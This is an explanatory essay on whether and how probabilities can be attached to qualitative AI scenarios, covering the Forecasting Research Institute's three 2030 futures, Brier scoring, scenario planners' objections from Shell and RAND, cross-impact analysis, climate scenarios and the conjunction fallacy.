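# Assigning probabilities to qualitative scenarios about the future of AI

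## What does a probability attached to an AI scenario claim?

A scenario is a prose description of a possible future, usually one of a small set. Planners use scenarios to think about matters they cannot predict well. The technique began in the 1950s with the US military, notably among the strategist Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, and later spread to business and environmental research (Goeminne and Mutombo, *The Field of Scenarios*). Scenarios are now also common in writing about artificial intelligence, where a typical set ranges from a future in which progress stalls to one in which machines outperform people at nearly everything.

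Some authors only describe possible futures. Others put a percentage on each one, or ask experts to do so. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 14% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030, according to the Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. A reader learns something about economists from that figure, but it is harder to say how much they learn about 2030. When a meteorologist gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, a rain gauge will show within a day or so whether it rained, but no such instrument measures rapid AI progress.

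### Stories, end states and labels

People use the word "scenario" for several different things, and a probability suits some of them better than others.

Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who wrote *The Year 2000* (1967), used "scenario" only for a story about a course of events, with its decisions and turning points. They called a description of how things stand at some date an "image of the future". Goeminne and Mutombo note that practitioners now call both scenarios.

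The best-known recent story about AI is *AI 2027*, a 2025 narrative in which AI systems take over AI research and events then move very fast. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that on the most important points the team tried to write down what it thought most likely. It then had to fill in many details. During the project, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the "intelligence explosion", the point at which AI-driven research starts to accelerate itself, from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. The median is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event has even odds of having happened. The mode is the single most likely year, and it can easily have a probability of only 20% if the rest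 is spread thinly over many other years.

A story can be the most likely one its authors know of and still be very unlikely. Suppose it contains 20 developments, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it. The chance that all 20 happen is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and real narratives contain far more than 20 details. Adam Kahane, a scenario planner at Shell, concluded that the future can vary in so many ways that the chance of one particular scenario coming true is "infinitesimal". *Scenarios, probability and possible futures* (Ha-Duong, 2006) quotes him and makes the point mathematically. If the range of describable futures is large, a handful of precisely described ones have practically no probability between them. The literal answer to "How likely is *AI 2027*?" is therefore close to zero, but people who ask it usually want to know the chance of a future that resembles the story in the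 ways that matter.

An end-state scenario describes the situation at a given time, such as the last day of 2030, without specifying how it came about. Many chains of events could lead to the same situation, so it is at least as probable as any one of the stories that end in it. But a description of an end state can be as detailed as a story, and each extra detail that it strictly requires shrinks the set of futures that match.

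A label for a class of futures avoids this. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four "scenario classes" in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In these classes, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each class has variants. "Progress continues", for instance, includes one future with AI that is forgetful and another with AI that works only in the digital world. The paper assigns no probabilities, but someone could assign one to each class. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of all the separate futures in it, so it can be large even when the probability of each future is tiny.

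A probability attached to an AI scenario nearly always makes sense only as the probability of a class of possible futures. But the scenario's description often reads like an account of one particular future, so readers have to work out how far events could differ from it and still count as that scenario.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's three futures

The most fully developed example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has run a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have a top record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The institute wrote three scenarios for the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the Economic Effects survey, Karger,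 Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put these scenarios to economists, AI industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is the full paper on that survey and the source of the 14% figure.

| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems; breakthroughs still come from human-run labs | Automated labs with human assistants make quick advances in solar cells or fusion parts, though no revolutions | AI researchers finish years of work in months or even days, with results such as tailor-made cancer cures |
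| Software work | AI handles about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI handles almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Creative work | Decent short stories; novels need heavy rewriting; songs on a par with an ordinary major-label release | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing; songs as good as the best from today's labels | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer or Booker Prize; albums worthy of the top Grammy |
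| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing while they do the dishes |

Each full description runs to several paragraphs and also covers driving, customer service, holiday bookings and factory work. In the slow scenario, no car can yet drive itself everywhere. In the moderate scenario, robo-taxis go wherever a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, they are also 99.9% safer on average than human-driven cars.

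The scenarios concern what AI can do, not how widely it is used. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep capable systems out of use. If AI could do all bookkeeping in 2030 but clients insisted on human bookkeepers, the technology would still count towards rapid progress, and the continued employment of bookkeepers would not be evidence against rapid progress. The distinction matters when people compare a scenario with the world around them, because they mostly see adoption.

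A system also has a capability only if it performs the task about as reliably as human professionals do, and at a computing cost no higher than the salary of a suitable professional in 2025 "using the same amount of time". An AI that wrote a prize-worthy novel using ten million dollars' worth of computing would not qualify. Read literally, the cost rule would also exclude a machine that did a month's research in an hour if it cost more than an hour's pay. Karger and colleagues probably don't intend this, since elsewhere they say only that AI must do the work as inexpensively as humans do today.

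The Forecasting Research Institute has since used these scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. These are conditional forecasts, which assume that a particular scenario has happened, so any ambiguity in "rapid" also makes the $70 billion forecast ambiguous. The same publication summarizes the rapid scenario as AI that can match or surpass "the best humans" across cognitive and physical tasks. The full scenario text sets a lower bar for household robots, which need only be faster and more reliable than most people.

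### Degrees of belief and how to grade them

Forecasters treat a probability for moderate progress as a degree of belief, meaning how confident a particular person is, given what that person knows. It cannot directly be a frequency, because the end of 2030 will come only once, whereas a die can be rolled a few thousand times to check that it has a one in six chance of landing on four. A bet is one traditional way to make degrees of belief concrete. If someone's probability for moderate progress is 50%, they would consider 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if moderate progress comes about and nothing otherwise.

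Ha-Duong argues that probability suits randomness, as with a card drawn from a well-shuffled deck, and that other kinds of ignorance call for other tools. One such kind is vagueness, as in the word "tall". Many Bayesians, who treat probability as degree of belief, hold instead that it can express any judgment of plausibility. The distinction between randomness and vagueness is useful even to someone who rejects Ha-Duong's conclusion. Two people could know every fact about the machines of 2030 and still disagree about whether progress had been moderate, because they mean different things by "moderate".

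A degree of belief is personal but can still be criticized. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% probability, about 70 of them should happen. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and a single three-way question about 2030 will produce only one result. Adding respondents does not help much, because they will all be judged against the same result. A forecaster's past record can be indirect evidence that their numbers deserve attention, which is the reason for putting superforecasters on a panel.

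Calibration is also too easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. A scoring rule can take account of both calibration and boldness by grading each forecast against what happened. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the sum, over all the options, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the option came true and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst possible.

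Take a forecaster who gives 25% to slow progress, 50% to moderate and 25% to rapid. If moderate wins, the score is

(0.25 − 0)² + (0.50 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.375.

If rapid wins, it is

(0.25 − 0)² + (0.50 − 0)² + (0.25 − 1)² = 0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.5625 = 0.875,

and by symmetry it is 0.875 if slow wins. Someone who shrugs and gives each option a third scores 0.667 in every case. The 25/50/25 forecaster has thus taken a small gamble. Compared with the shrug, they gain 0.292 if moderate wins and lose 0.208 if it does not, so the gamble pays on average as long as the true chance of moderate is above about 42%.

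The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes 25/50/25. If they report it, they expect a score halfway between 0.375 and 0.875, or 0.625. If they pretend to be certain of moderate progress, they score 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1. Bluffing gives a worse expected score because the rule squares the differences between forecast and outcome. If it added up the absolute differences instead, the honest forecast would average 1.25 and the bluff 1, so the forecaster would have reason to exaggerate.

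The rule ignores the order of slow, moderate and rapid. If the outcome is rapid, a forecast of 50/25/25 and one of 25/50/25 both score 0.875, even though the second put its largest share on moderate, the option next to rapid. Some other proper rules give credit for near misses.

Each of these calculations requires someone to determine which of the three scenarios occurred, then assign it a 1 and the other two a 0. Until someone can do that, the 25/50/25 forecast has no score.

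### Three conditions

Deciding which scenario won first requires a description that separates futures that fit it from futures that don't. "No human freelancer does better than AI" comes fairly close. "AI is an effective collaborator", from the moderate scenario, does not, so respondents have to rely on the examples around it. The problem is starker in LEAP, whose panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts on average gave 35% to a "technology of the century", like electricity, and 24% to a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture. These examples are vivid, but there is a lot of room between them, so two panellists could draw the line in quite different places.

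The options must also form a partition, a list of possibilities of which exactly one must come true. Otherwise there is no reason for the percentages to add up to 100. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes five futures that deliberately do not form a partition. It says that they are "not mutually exclusive" and that the real future will include elements of each. The method also leaves gaps. For the first edition, officials combined the two extremes of five uncertainties to get 32 scenarios. They discarded the implausible and incoherent ones to reach a shortlist of 13, and experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative. This is a sensible way to choose test cases for policy, which was the office's aim, and the office attached no likelihoods to the scenarios. Percentages added afterwards would not have to total 100, because some futures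 fit two scenarios and others fit none.

Finally, people need an agreed way to settle the result. The Economic Effects survey also asked about US economic growth, which official statistics will settle. No official statistics track the three scenarios, so the survey asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts choosing the best match at the end of 2030.

A question can meet some of these conditions and miss others. Either some AI system will be conscious at the end of 2030 or none will. These two outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, but there is no agreed way to tell which has occurred. Conversely, a panel could decide by vote which of the British government's five futures had arrived, but the five would still overlap.

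### Unscorable and meaningless

A probability can be meaningful even if nobody can ever check it, although critics of scenario probabilities sometimes conflate being uncheckable with being meaningless. If someone tosses a coin off a ship, no one will ever find out how it landed on the sea bed, but "50% heads" is still a clear and reasonable belief.

The LEAP forecasts contain a practical version of the coin. If AI progress turns out to be slow, no one will be able to score the $70 billion forecast for cybercrime under rapid progress, because its condition will not have been met. The forecast could still have been useful. A bank that took rapid progress seriously in 2026 might have used it to decide how much to spend on security. Someone who gives rapid progress 60% has reason to plan differently from someone who gives it 5% before the outcome is known, whether or not anyone later scores their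 forecasts.

A probability that cannot be scored still seems to be a probability, but its holder gets no correction from the result, and outsiders have less evidence for deciding whether to trust it. A strict reader of the betting definition could object that a ticket that never pays out has no fair price, so an unscorable probability is not really a probability. But the bet is only a way to measure confidence, and people stake money and effort on such beliefs all the time without a bookmaker.

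The charge that these probabilities are meaningless needs different evidence, such as people giving different numbers despite having the same expectations. Suppose one person gives "significant AI progress" a 60% probability and another gives it 20%, but questioning shows that they expect exactly the same machines with exactly the same probabilities. They disagree only about what counts as "significant". Each number may have a definite meaning to the person who gave it, but the average, 40%, isn't the probability of any particular outcome. Publishing that average in a survey would present a disagreement about vocabulary as uncertainty about the future.

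## Why do many scenario planners refuse to give probabilities?

Many professional scenario planners would decline to put 14%, or any other figure, on rapid AI progress, because they think a probability can spoil a scenario even when the description is clear. Planners formed this view before the debate about AI, in military and corporate work, where they used scenarios to make powerful people think about events those people preferred to ignore.

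### From the Air Force to Shell

Herman Kahn's early scenarios at RAND described different paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) recounts that Kahn used them to convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. Kahn insisted that the scenarios were hypothetical, so he had no use for probabilities.

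Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, later approached Kahn about using the technique in business. Both described end states instead of his sequences of events. Wilson's team wrote four futures for the American consumer market in 1980 and gave each an intuitive probability, while Wack's team gave no probabilities. Wilson stopped giving them after he moved to the consulting group at SRI International, where he worked closely with Shell's planners. Peter Schwartz learned the method at both SRI and Shell. Leaving out probabilities was close to a rule among scenario planners by the time he co-founded the consultancy Global Business Network in 1988 and wrote *The Art of the Long View*, which became the standard guide for practitioners.

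In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today. Managers learn to trust their forecasts, which then fail when conditions change and managers need them most. Millett reports that a colleague remembered Wack calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

Yet Wack himself relied on judgments of likelihood. In 1972 his team showed Shell's managers six scenarios in two families. In the A family, a disruption to the oil supply pushed prices up sharply, and Wack calls this family the most likely outcome. In the B family, enough energy somehow became available. He included it mainly to show managers how much they would have to believe to keep building refineries and ordering tankers as usual.

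One scenario in the B family was called "three miracles", and the first miracle was in exploration. Shell's specialists saw a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province, but only a very small chance of finding them in all the provinces at once. If there were five provinces with independent results, for instance, the chance would be 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. Wack used this argument from probability to discredit a future that many of his managers took for granted. By 1973, before the oil embargo that October, he had dropped the B family and was treating the disruption as certain, with only its timing and size in doubt.

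### Four objections and some replies

Wack's article does not explicitly argue against probabilities. Millett collected the objections that planners from Shell, SRI and Global Business Network raised over the following decades.

One reason is false precision, since a planner who writes "35%" appears to have measured something. In *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde quote the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or the price of copper twenty years ahead. They also borrow an example in which a woman called Miss Julie has to bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match very well and expects it to be close. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that a professional is playing an amateur and is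 certain to win, but she doesn't know which player is the professional. She might give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, although many people would bet only on the first.

The example proves that a probability leaves out how much evidence lies behind it, but not that any of the three 50% figures is wrong. Miss Julie could add that her figure for the third match would jump to nearly 0% or 100% if someone told her which player was the professional, while almost nothing she could learn before the first match would move her far from 50%. AI forecasters could also say how much new evidence might change their figures. Economists who give rapid progress a 14% chance after long study produce the same survey results as economists who give it 14% on a hunch, and readers would like to know which they were. If 14% only looks too exact, the economists can give a range, such as 5% to 25%.

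Planners also fear that numbers draw everyone's attention to a single "most likely" future. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* reports that Michael Jefferson, formerly Shell's chief economist, has said Shell left out probabilities in the 1970s for this reason. Participants lost interest in futures with low probabilities, including ones that could do the company great damage. This observation about meetings is sound, but the participants' mistake was to treat unlikely futures as unimportant. A 5% chance of losing a billion dollars is an expected loss of $50 million, while a 60% chance of losing $20 million is an expected loss of only $12 million. Planners have to estimate the probabilities to make that comparison.

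The third complaint is that probabilities require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, while the distant future contains possibilities that nobody has thought of. Derbyshire and colleagues report that Shell's planners held this view. *The Scenario Culture* (2019), a paper on scenarios in climate, energy and insurance, also describes probabilities as "ill-defined" when a set of scenarios has gaps. Its example is a set of energy scenarios that each specify an exact path for the price of electricity. The real price is unlikely to follow any of them.

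This is a good reason to reject percentages that add up to 100 across an incomplete list, but a poor reason to refuse a probability for a single, clearly bounded scenario, which either happens or doesn't. A forecaster can give 20% to AI outdoing every human freelancer by the end of 2030 without listing the other ways 2030 might turn out. If there are several scenarios that do not overlap, the forecaster can add one called "something else", as *The Scenario Culture* suggests.

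Finally, teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but can rarely agree on its probability. Practitioners want managers to leave the workshop united and ready to act, and arguing over percentages makes that harder. But the managers may still disagree widely, since one who gives a scenario 5% and one who gives it 60% can both call it plausible. Some methods use such disagreements. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts write down their own estimates, discuss the differences, and then agree on a distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion.

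Stephen Millett, who had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, most of them with probabilities, thought planners could not get readers to treat all scenarios equally by refusing to give probabilities. In his experience, teams and executives come to favour, without saying so, the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to reflect company culture and wishful thinking. Having to give a number forces them to consider a likely future they dislike and to explain their reasons, which colleagues can then challenge. They can also revise the number when news arrives.

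Millett is not neutral, since he managed the reprogramming of a commercial software package that computes scenario probabilities. He also relies on experience rather than a controlled comparison. Still, Wack's treatment of the three miracles is a fair example of what Millett describes. Millett's answer to whether planners should use probabilities is "Yes, when...". He would use them where a company has the time and budget and its managers are comfortable with numbers. Elsewhere he would leave Shell's method as it is.

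### Computing a scenario's probability

The software belonged to a rival tradition that also began at RAND. Two of Kahn's colleagues there, Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer, devised cross-impact analysis, which builds scenarios from separate factors and estimates how likely each combination is. Selwyn Enzer, an associate of Helmer's, later helped the Battelle Memorial Institute, a large research organisation, develop its own version.

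Experts first choose the factors that matter and list two to four possible states for each in the target year. They give every state a starting probability, as if nothing were known about the other factors. They then fill in a table showing how much each state would raise or lower the probability of every state of the other factors. A program uses these entries to adjust the starting probabilities until each state has either occurred or not, which leaves one complete scenario. It repeats this from different starting points and ranks the scenarios by how often they come up.

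Suppose that in 2030 AI chips will be either plentiful or scarce and AI progress will be either fast or slow, and that experts give each of these four states a probability of 50%. If the two factors were independent, each of the four combinations, such as plentiful chips with fast progress, would have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

Now suppose the experts think that plentiful chips would double the odds of fast progress and scarce chips would halve them. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 1 if chips are plentiful, a probability of about 67%, and 1 to 2 if chips are scarce, or about 33%. The chance of both plentiful chips and fast progress is therefore 0.5 × 0.67, or about 33%.

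Progress can also influence chip supply. The experts might think that fast progress creates enough demand to halve the odds of plentiful chips, while slow progress doubles those odds. A program that settles the rate of progress first will then give the combination of plentiful chips and fast progress a probability of only 0.5 × 0.33, or about 17%.

| Combination in 2030 | No influence | Chips settled first | Progress settled first |
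|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful chips, fast progress | 25% | 33% | 17% |
| Plentiful chips, slow progress | 25% | 17% | 33% |
| Scarce chips, fast progress | 25% | 17% | 33% |
| Scarce chips, slow progress | 25% | 33% | 17% |

If the program settles chips first in half of its runs and progress first in the other half, every combination comes out at 25%, as if the experts had said nothing about influence. Their two judgments make sense as a sequence of events, in which cheap chips speed up research and the research then uses up the chips. But they can't both describe how often plentiful chips and fast progress will occur together in 2030. Experts using the method need to know whether to judge causes over time or the situation on the final date, because the choice can change the result by a factor of two.

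The method also requires a great deal of judgment. Battelle's projects used as many as 24 factors. With three states per factor, there are about 282 billion (3^24) possible combinations, and the experts must fill in a table of nearly 5,000 cells. No panel can think hard about each cell. Millett values the calculation because it makes the experts' assumptions visible and works out their consequences, but the resulting probabilities are still the experts' opinions.

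### Plausibility and potential surprise

Planners who refuse to give probabilities generally call their scenarios "plausible", a word that has caused plenty of confusion. Derbyshire reports that Rafael Ramirez and Cynthia Selin found some authors who treat the possible as part of the probable and others who do the reverse. They traced the disagreement to three cultural clashes: between people who prefer words and those who prefer numbers, between those who hope to get near to prediction and those who think it impossible, and between practitioners who treat their work as an art and those who treat it as a science. The side a planner takes in these clashes tends to determine their view of probability before they look at any particular case. Ramirez and Selin wanted the field to stop choosing between plausibility and probability and to try combining them.

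By the middle of the century, the British economist G. L. S. Shackle had already proposed a more exact version of plausibility. He suggested that people measure how surprised they would be by an outcome if it happened while they still saw the world as they do now. The scale runs from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for one that seems impossible. In the 1980s, Shackle wrote to Jefferson of the "essential unity" between his ideas and Shell's scenarios.

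Degrees of surprise, unlike probabilities, do not have to add up to a fixed total. Suppose a planner gives slow progress 30%, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 20%, and a colleague points out that a war could halt chip production and lead to a future unlike any of the three. If the planner gives the new scenario 10%, she has to take 10 percentage points from the others. Shackle disliked this, because hearing about a fourth possibility does not make the first three any less possible. On his scale, the planner can rate all three at zero surprise and add the war at zero as well, without changing the first three ratings.

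Forecasters usually reply that the planner can reserve some probability for "something else" and give the war its 10% out of that. Shackle answered that a planner who adds such a category is only admitting that the list is incomplete, but that admission seems to be a point in the category's favour. If the planner had reserved only 4% and now decides that the war deserves 10%, the probabilities of the original three scenarios must shrink after all, but the planner has then learned that they were too high.

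Shackle also argued that frequencies are useless for what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances in which people make them. Shell, for example, could not repeat its decision to cut capacity ahead of the 1970s oil crises a hundred times to see how often it worked. Shackle was right about frequencies, but a probability can also be a degree of belief, which doesn't require repetition, as Derbyshire acknowledges. Derbyshire still thinks the problem of making probabilities add up is enough reason to use plausibility instead.

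Potential surprise is more flexible than probability, but it is less precise and harder to test. Two people who give rapid AI progress probabilities of 20% and 60% might both say that it would not surprise them, which hides a disagreement that matters to anyone deciding how to spend money. A planner who rates an event as impossible is wrong if it happens, but no outcome can contradict a planner who gives every scenario zero surprise. Shackle's question is an excellent way to make sure that a list of scenarios is wide enough, but it can't replace the percentages in a survey like LEAP, whose users want to know how much more likely one future is than another.

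### How many scenarios, and how likely?

Planners who won't publish probabilities still worry that readers will assign their own, and this shows in their advice on how many scenarios to write. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, describes a best, a middle and a worst case as the usual set. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* advises against sets of three: "Show three and people always pick the middle one." It recommends at least four, so that readers have to discover which way they lean.

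"Always" is a consultant's impression from 25 years of practice, though psychology experiments have shown that a list of options can affect the probabilities people give. The warning applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress. A respondent who likes to avoid extremes can favour "moderate" without reading that it includes household robots as fast as most people and novels good enough for a mainstream publisher.

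McKinsey also tells planners not to arrange scenarios along a single scale from very good to very bad, because the future varies in more than one way. Wack similarly criticized scenarios that merely put oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. They are probably right about planning, but a single scale makes it much easier to assign probabilities. Every future falls somewhere along it, so an author who marks clear boundaries needs little extra work to get scenarios that cover every future without overlapping. A set that varies chip supply, public trust and international rivalry all at once is better for making a minister think, but much worse for assigning probabilities.

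Some guides to scenario planning, including Schwartz's, recommend choosing scenarios of roughly equal likelihood so that readers can't dismiss any of them as far-fetched. An author who follows this advice has to estimate the probabilities, but does so without publishing them. If experts later put about 25% on each of four such scenarios, they have mostly confirmed that they would have drawn the boundaries between scenarios in the same places. The rule also excludes a disaster with a 3% chance, although McKinsey insists that planners include "stretch" scenarios of that kind. McKinsey also departs from the Shell tradition by saying that planners should always identify the most probable scenario, because decision-makers deserve a definite view.

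Shell itself often wrote only two scenarios. *Thinking long-term* (Millett 2011) describes Shell's 2008 energy scenarios, "Scramble" and "Blueprints", as the ends of a range, with the real future somewhere in between. Nobody expects the extremes themselves, so a probability for either scenario would not be useful. It would be useful to estimate the chance that events fall outside the range.

### The climate scenarios

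Climate research best shows what happens when an influential body withholds probabilities, because governments and companies have used climate scenarios for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, produced six scenarios in 1992 and a larger set in 2000 that described different paths for population, technology and emissions up to 2100. The IPCC gave no probabilities and asked readers to consider the scenarios equally sound.

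Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in 2001 to presenting climate scenarios without probabilities. He argued that policymakers needed to know how likely dangerous warming was and would make up their own numbers if experts gave them none. He also showed that treating every scenario as equally likely is not neutral, because the chance of passing a given temperature then depends on which scenarios and climate models are included. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments, and that societies cannot be studied that way. They feared that expert guesses would give a false impression of knowledge.

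Their reply is convincing about frequencies, but Schneider was asking for degrees of belief. A stronger argument against the IPCC giving probabilities is that the governments reading its reports may act on them. *The Scenario Culture* points out that governments set up the IPCC, and that the likelihood of each scenario depends on the effect the scenarios have. If the panel announced a 60% chance of very high emissions, alarmed governments might cut emissions and make the figure wrong. The panel could avoid part of this problem with a conditional forecast, which would estimate the probability of each path assuming governments adopt no new climate policies. Readers would then know that the estimates did not account for their own decisions.

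The next set, the Representative Concentration Pathways, had no probabilities either. The highest pathway, RCP8.5, assumes heavy use of fossil fuels, slow technical progress and no new policies to reduce emissions. Its emissions reach about three times today's level. Many researchers and journalists came to call it "business as usual". In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that this label was misleading, since RCP8.5 was an extreme case even among futures without climate policy and needed an enormous expansion of coal. Other scientists defended RCP8.5 that year, arguing that total emissions up to then had stayed very close to its path.

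The label "business as usual" caused much of the trouble, because it can mean "what happens if governments adopt no new policies", which is a condition, or "what will probably happen", which is a forecast. Although the authors had withheld a probability, readers inferred a rough one from the label. A study of flooding or crop failure under RCP8.5 could then look like a prediction, even when the researchers meant to test an extreme case.

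*The Scenario Culture* observes that decision makers will inevitably want some idea of relative likelihood, and suggests that analysts could at least rank the scenarios. A manager at National Grid, which publishes energy scenarios for Britain, said in 2014 that the company applied no probabilities and liked to believe each scenario was "equally plausible". He added that together they "define an envelope within which the true future lies". Taken literally, this assigns a probability of 100% to the future falling within the range the scenarios cover.

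*The Scenario Culture* notes that anyone who drops a scenario for being too unlikely implicitly estimates its probability. National Grid has argued for choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret, a method that needs no probabilities as long as the scenarios cover "a range of credible outcomes". But somebody still has to decide which outcomes are credible, and that is a judgment of likelihood.

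### The British government's five AI futures

Like Shell, the Government Office for Science declines to give probabilities. *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five futures and calls estimates of their likelihood "outside the scope". It presents the scenarios as tools for testing policy under deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and says that calculating probabilities cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. That is true, but a probability is a way to express uncertainty, and few forecasters expect it to remove any.

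The design of the exercise gives the office a better reason not to assign probabilities. None of the five futures includes any intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test a policy against each one. A probability for any of them would therefore be conditional on the government doing nothing. An official who read "30%" beside a future with mass unemployment would need to remember that the figure excluded anything their own department might do about it.

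The office's findings nevertheless include many forecasts in words. The office writes that AI systems "will likely" operate more autonomously by 2030 and handle a broader range of professional work, and that the market for the most advanced AI is "expected to remain highly concentrated". In one of its five futures, Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete to build the most advanced systems, and freely downloadable models nearly match the rest. If the finding about concentration is right, Open Frontier is less likely than not. The office has therefore implied how likely at least one of its scenarios is, though without a number and in a different part of the document.

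The five futures also fall into three technological trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. By 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in the first, matches most people at most cognitive tasks in the second, and beats experts at nearly all of them in the third. Readers looking for the official forecast will probably pick the second, because it is in the middle and "continues" suggests that nothing unusual happens. Forecasters could put percentages on these trajectories much more easily than on the five futures, since the trajectories differ mainly in how capable AI becomes. They would first need to know how many tasks count as "most" and which people the office means by "most humans".

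## Why do detailed stories seem more likely than they are?

Planners add detail to scenarios so that readers will take them seriously. Adding a detail that must also come true can never make a scenario more probable, yet readers often find a more detailed scenario easier to believe.

### The conjunction rule

The chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either one. This is called the conjunction rule, and it holds because every future that contains both a chip shortage and a recession also contains a recession.

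If the details of a story are independent, so that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others, their probabilities multiply. Ten independent details with a 90% chance each will all come true with a probability of 0.9^10, or 35%. At 80% each, the probability is only 0.8^10, or 11%, even though most people would call such a story plausible.

The details of a real scenario are rarely independent, because many of them depend on the same causes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research speeds up sharply. Each of ten details has a 99% chance if it does and an 81% chance if it doesn't. Every detail still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now 0.5 × 0.99^10 + 0.5 × 0.81^10, or 51%. If the details always all happen or all fail to happen, the chance is 90%. That is the maximum, because a story can't be more likely than its least likely detail.

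Details can also make each other less likely. If each of the ten details fails in 10% of futures and no two fail in the same future, then every future has one failed detail and the full set never happens.

| How the ten details are related | 90% each | 80% each |
|---|---|---|
| At least one always fails | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 35% | 11% |
| A shared cause helps in half of futures (99% against 81%, or 98% against 62%) | 51% | 41% |
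| All happen or none do | 90% | 80% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario includes, among many other things, robots that can fix the plumbing in any home. Someone who thinks such robots have an 8% chance of existing by the end of 2030 can't consistently give more than 8% to the scenario as written. But the survey asks which scenario will match reality best, so a future without these robots can still count as rapid. A respondent who gives the rapid scenario 14% is therefore estimating the chance that it will be the closest match, which can be higher than the chance that everything in it will happen.

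### Linda and the professional forecasters

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow the conjunction rule. They told 142 students about a fictional woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

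Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" seems to fit her better than "bank teller" alone.

To check whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable, the psychologists changed the wording to a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement. In a new group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When asked which statement they would bet on for a $10 prize, 56% of people chose the worse bet. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better on a rating version of the problem, but 36% still made the mistake.

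Knowing the subject did little to prevent this error. In a similar test, practising physicians ranked how likely various symptoms were in a patient with a blood clot in the lung. They tended to rate partial paralysis together with shortness of breath as more likely than partial paralysis, because shortness of breath is typical of the condition. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the physicians broke the rule. Nearly all of them said afterwards that they had not assumed a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

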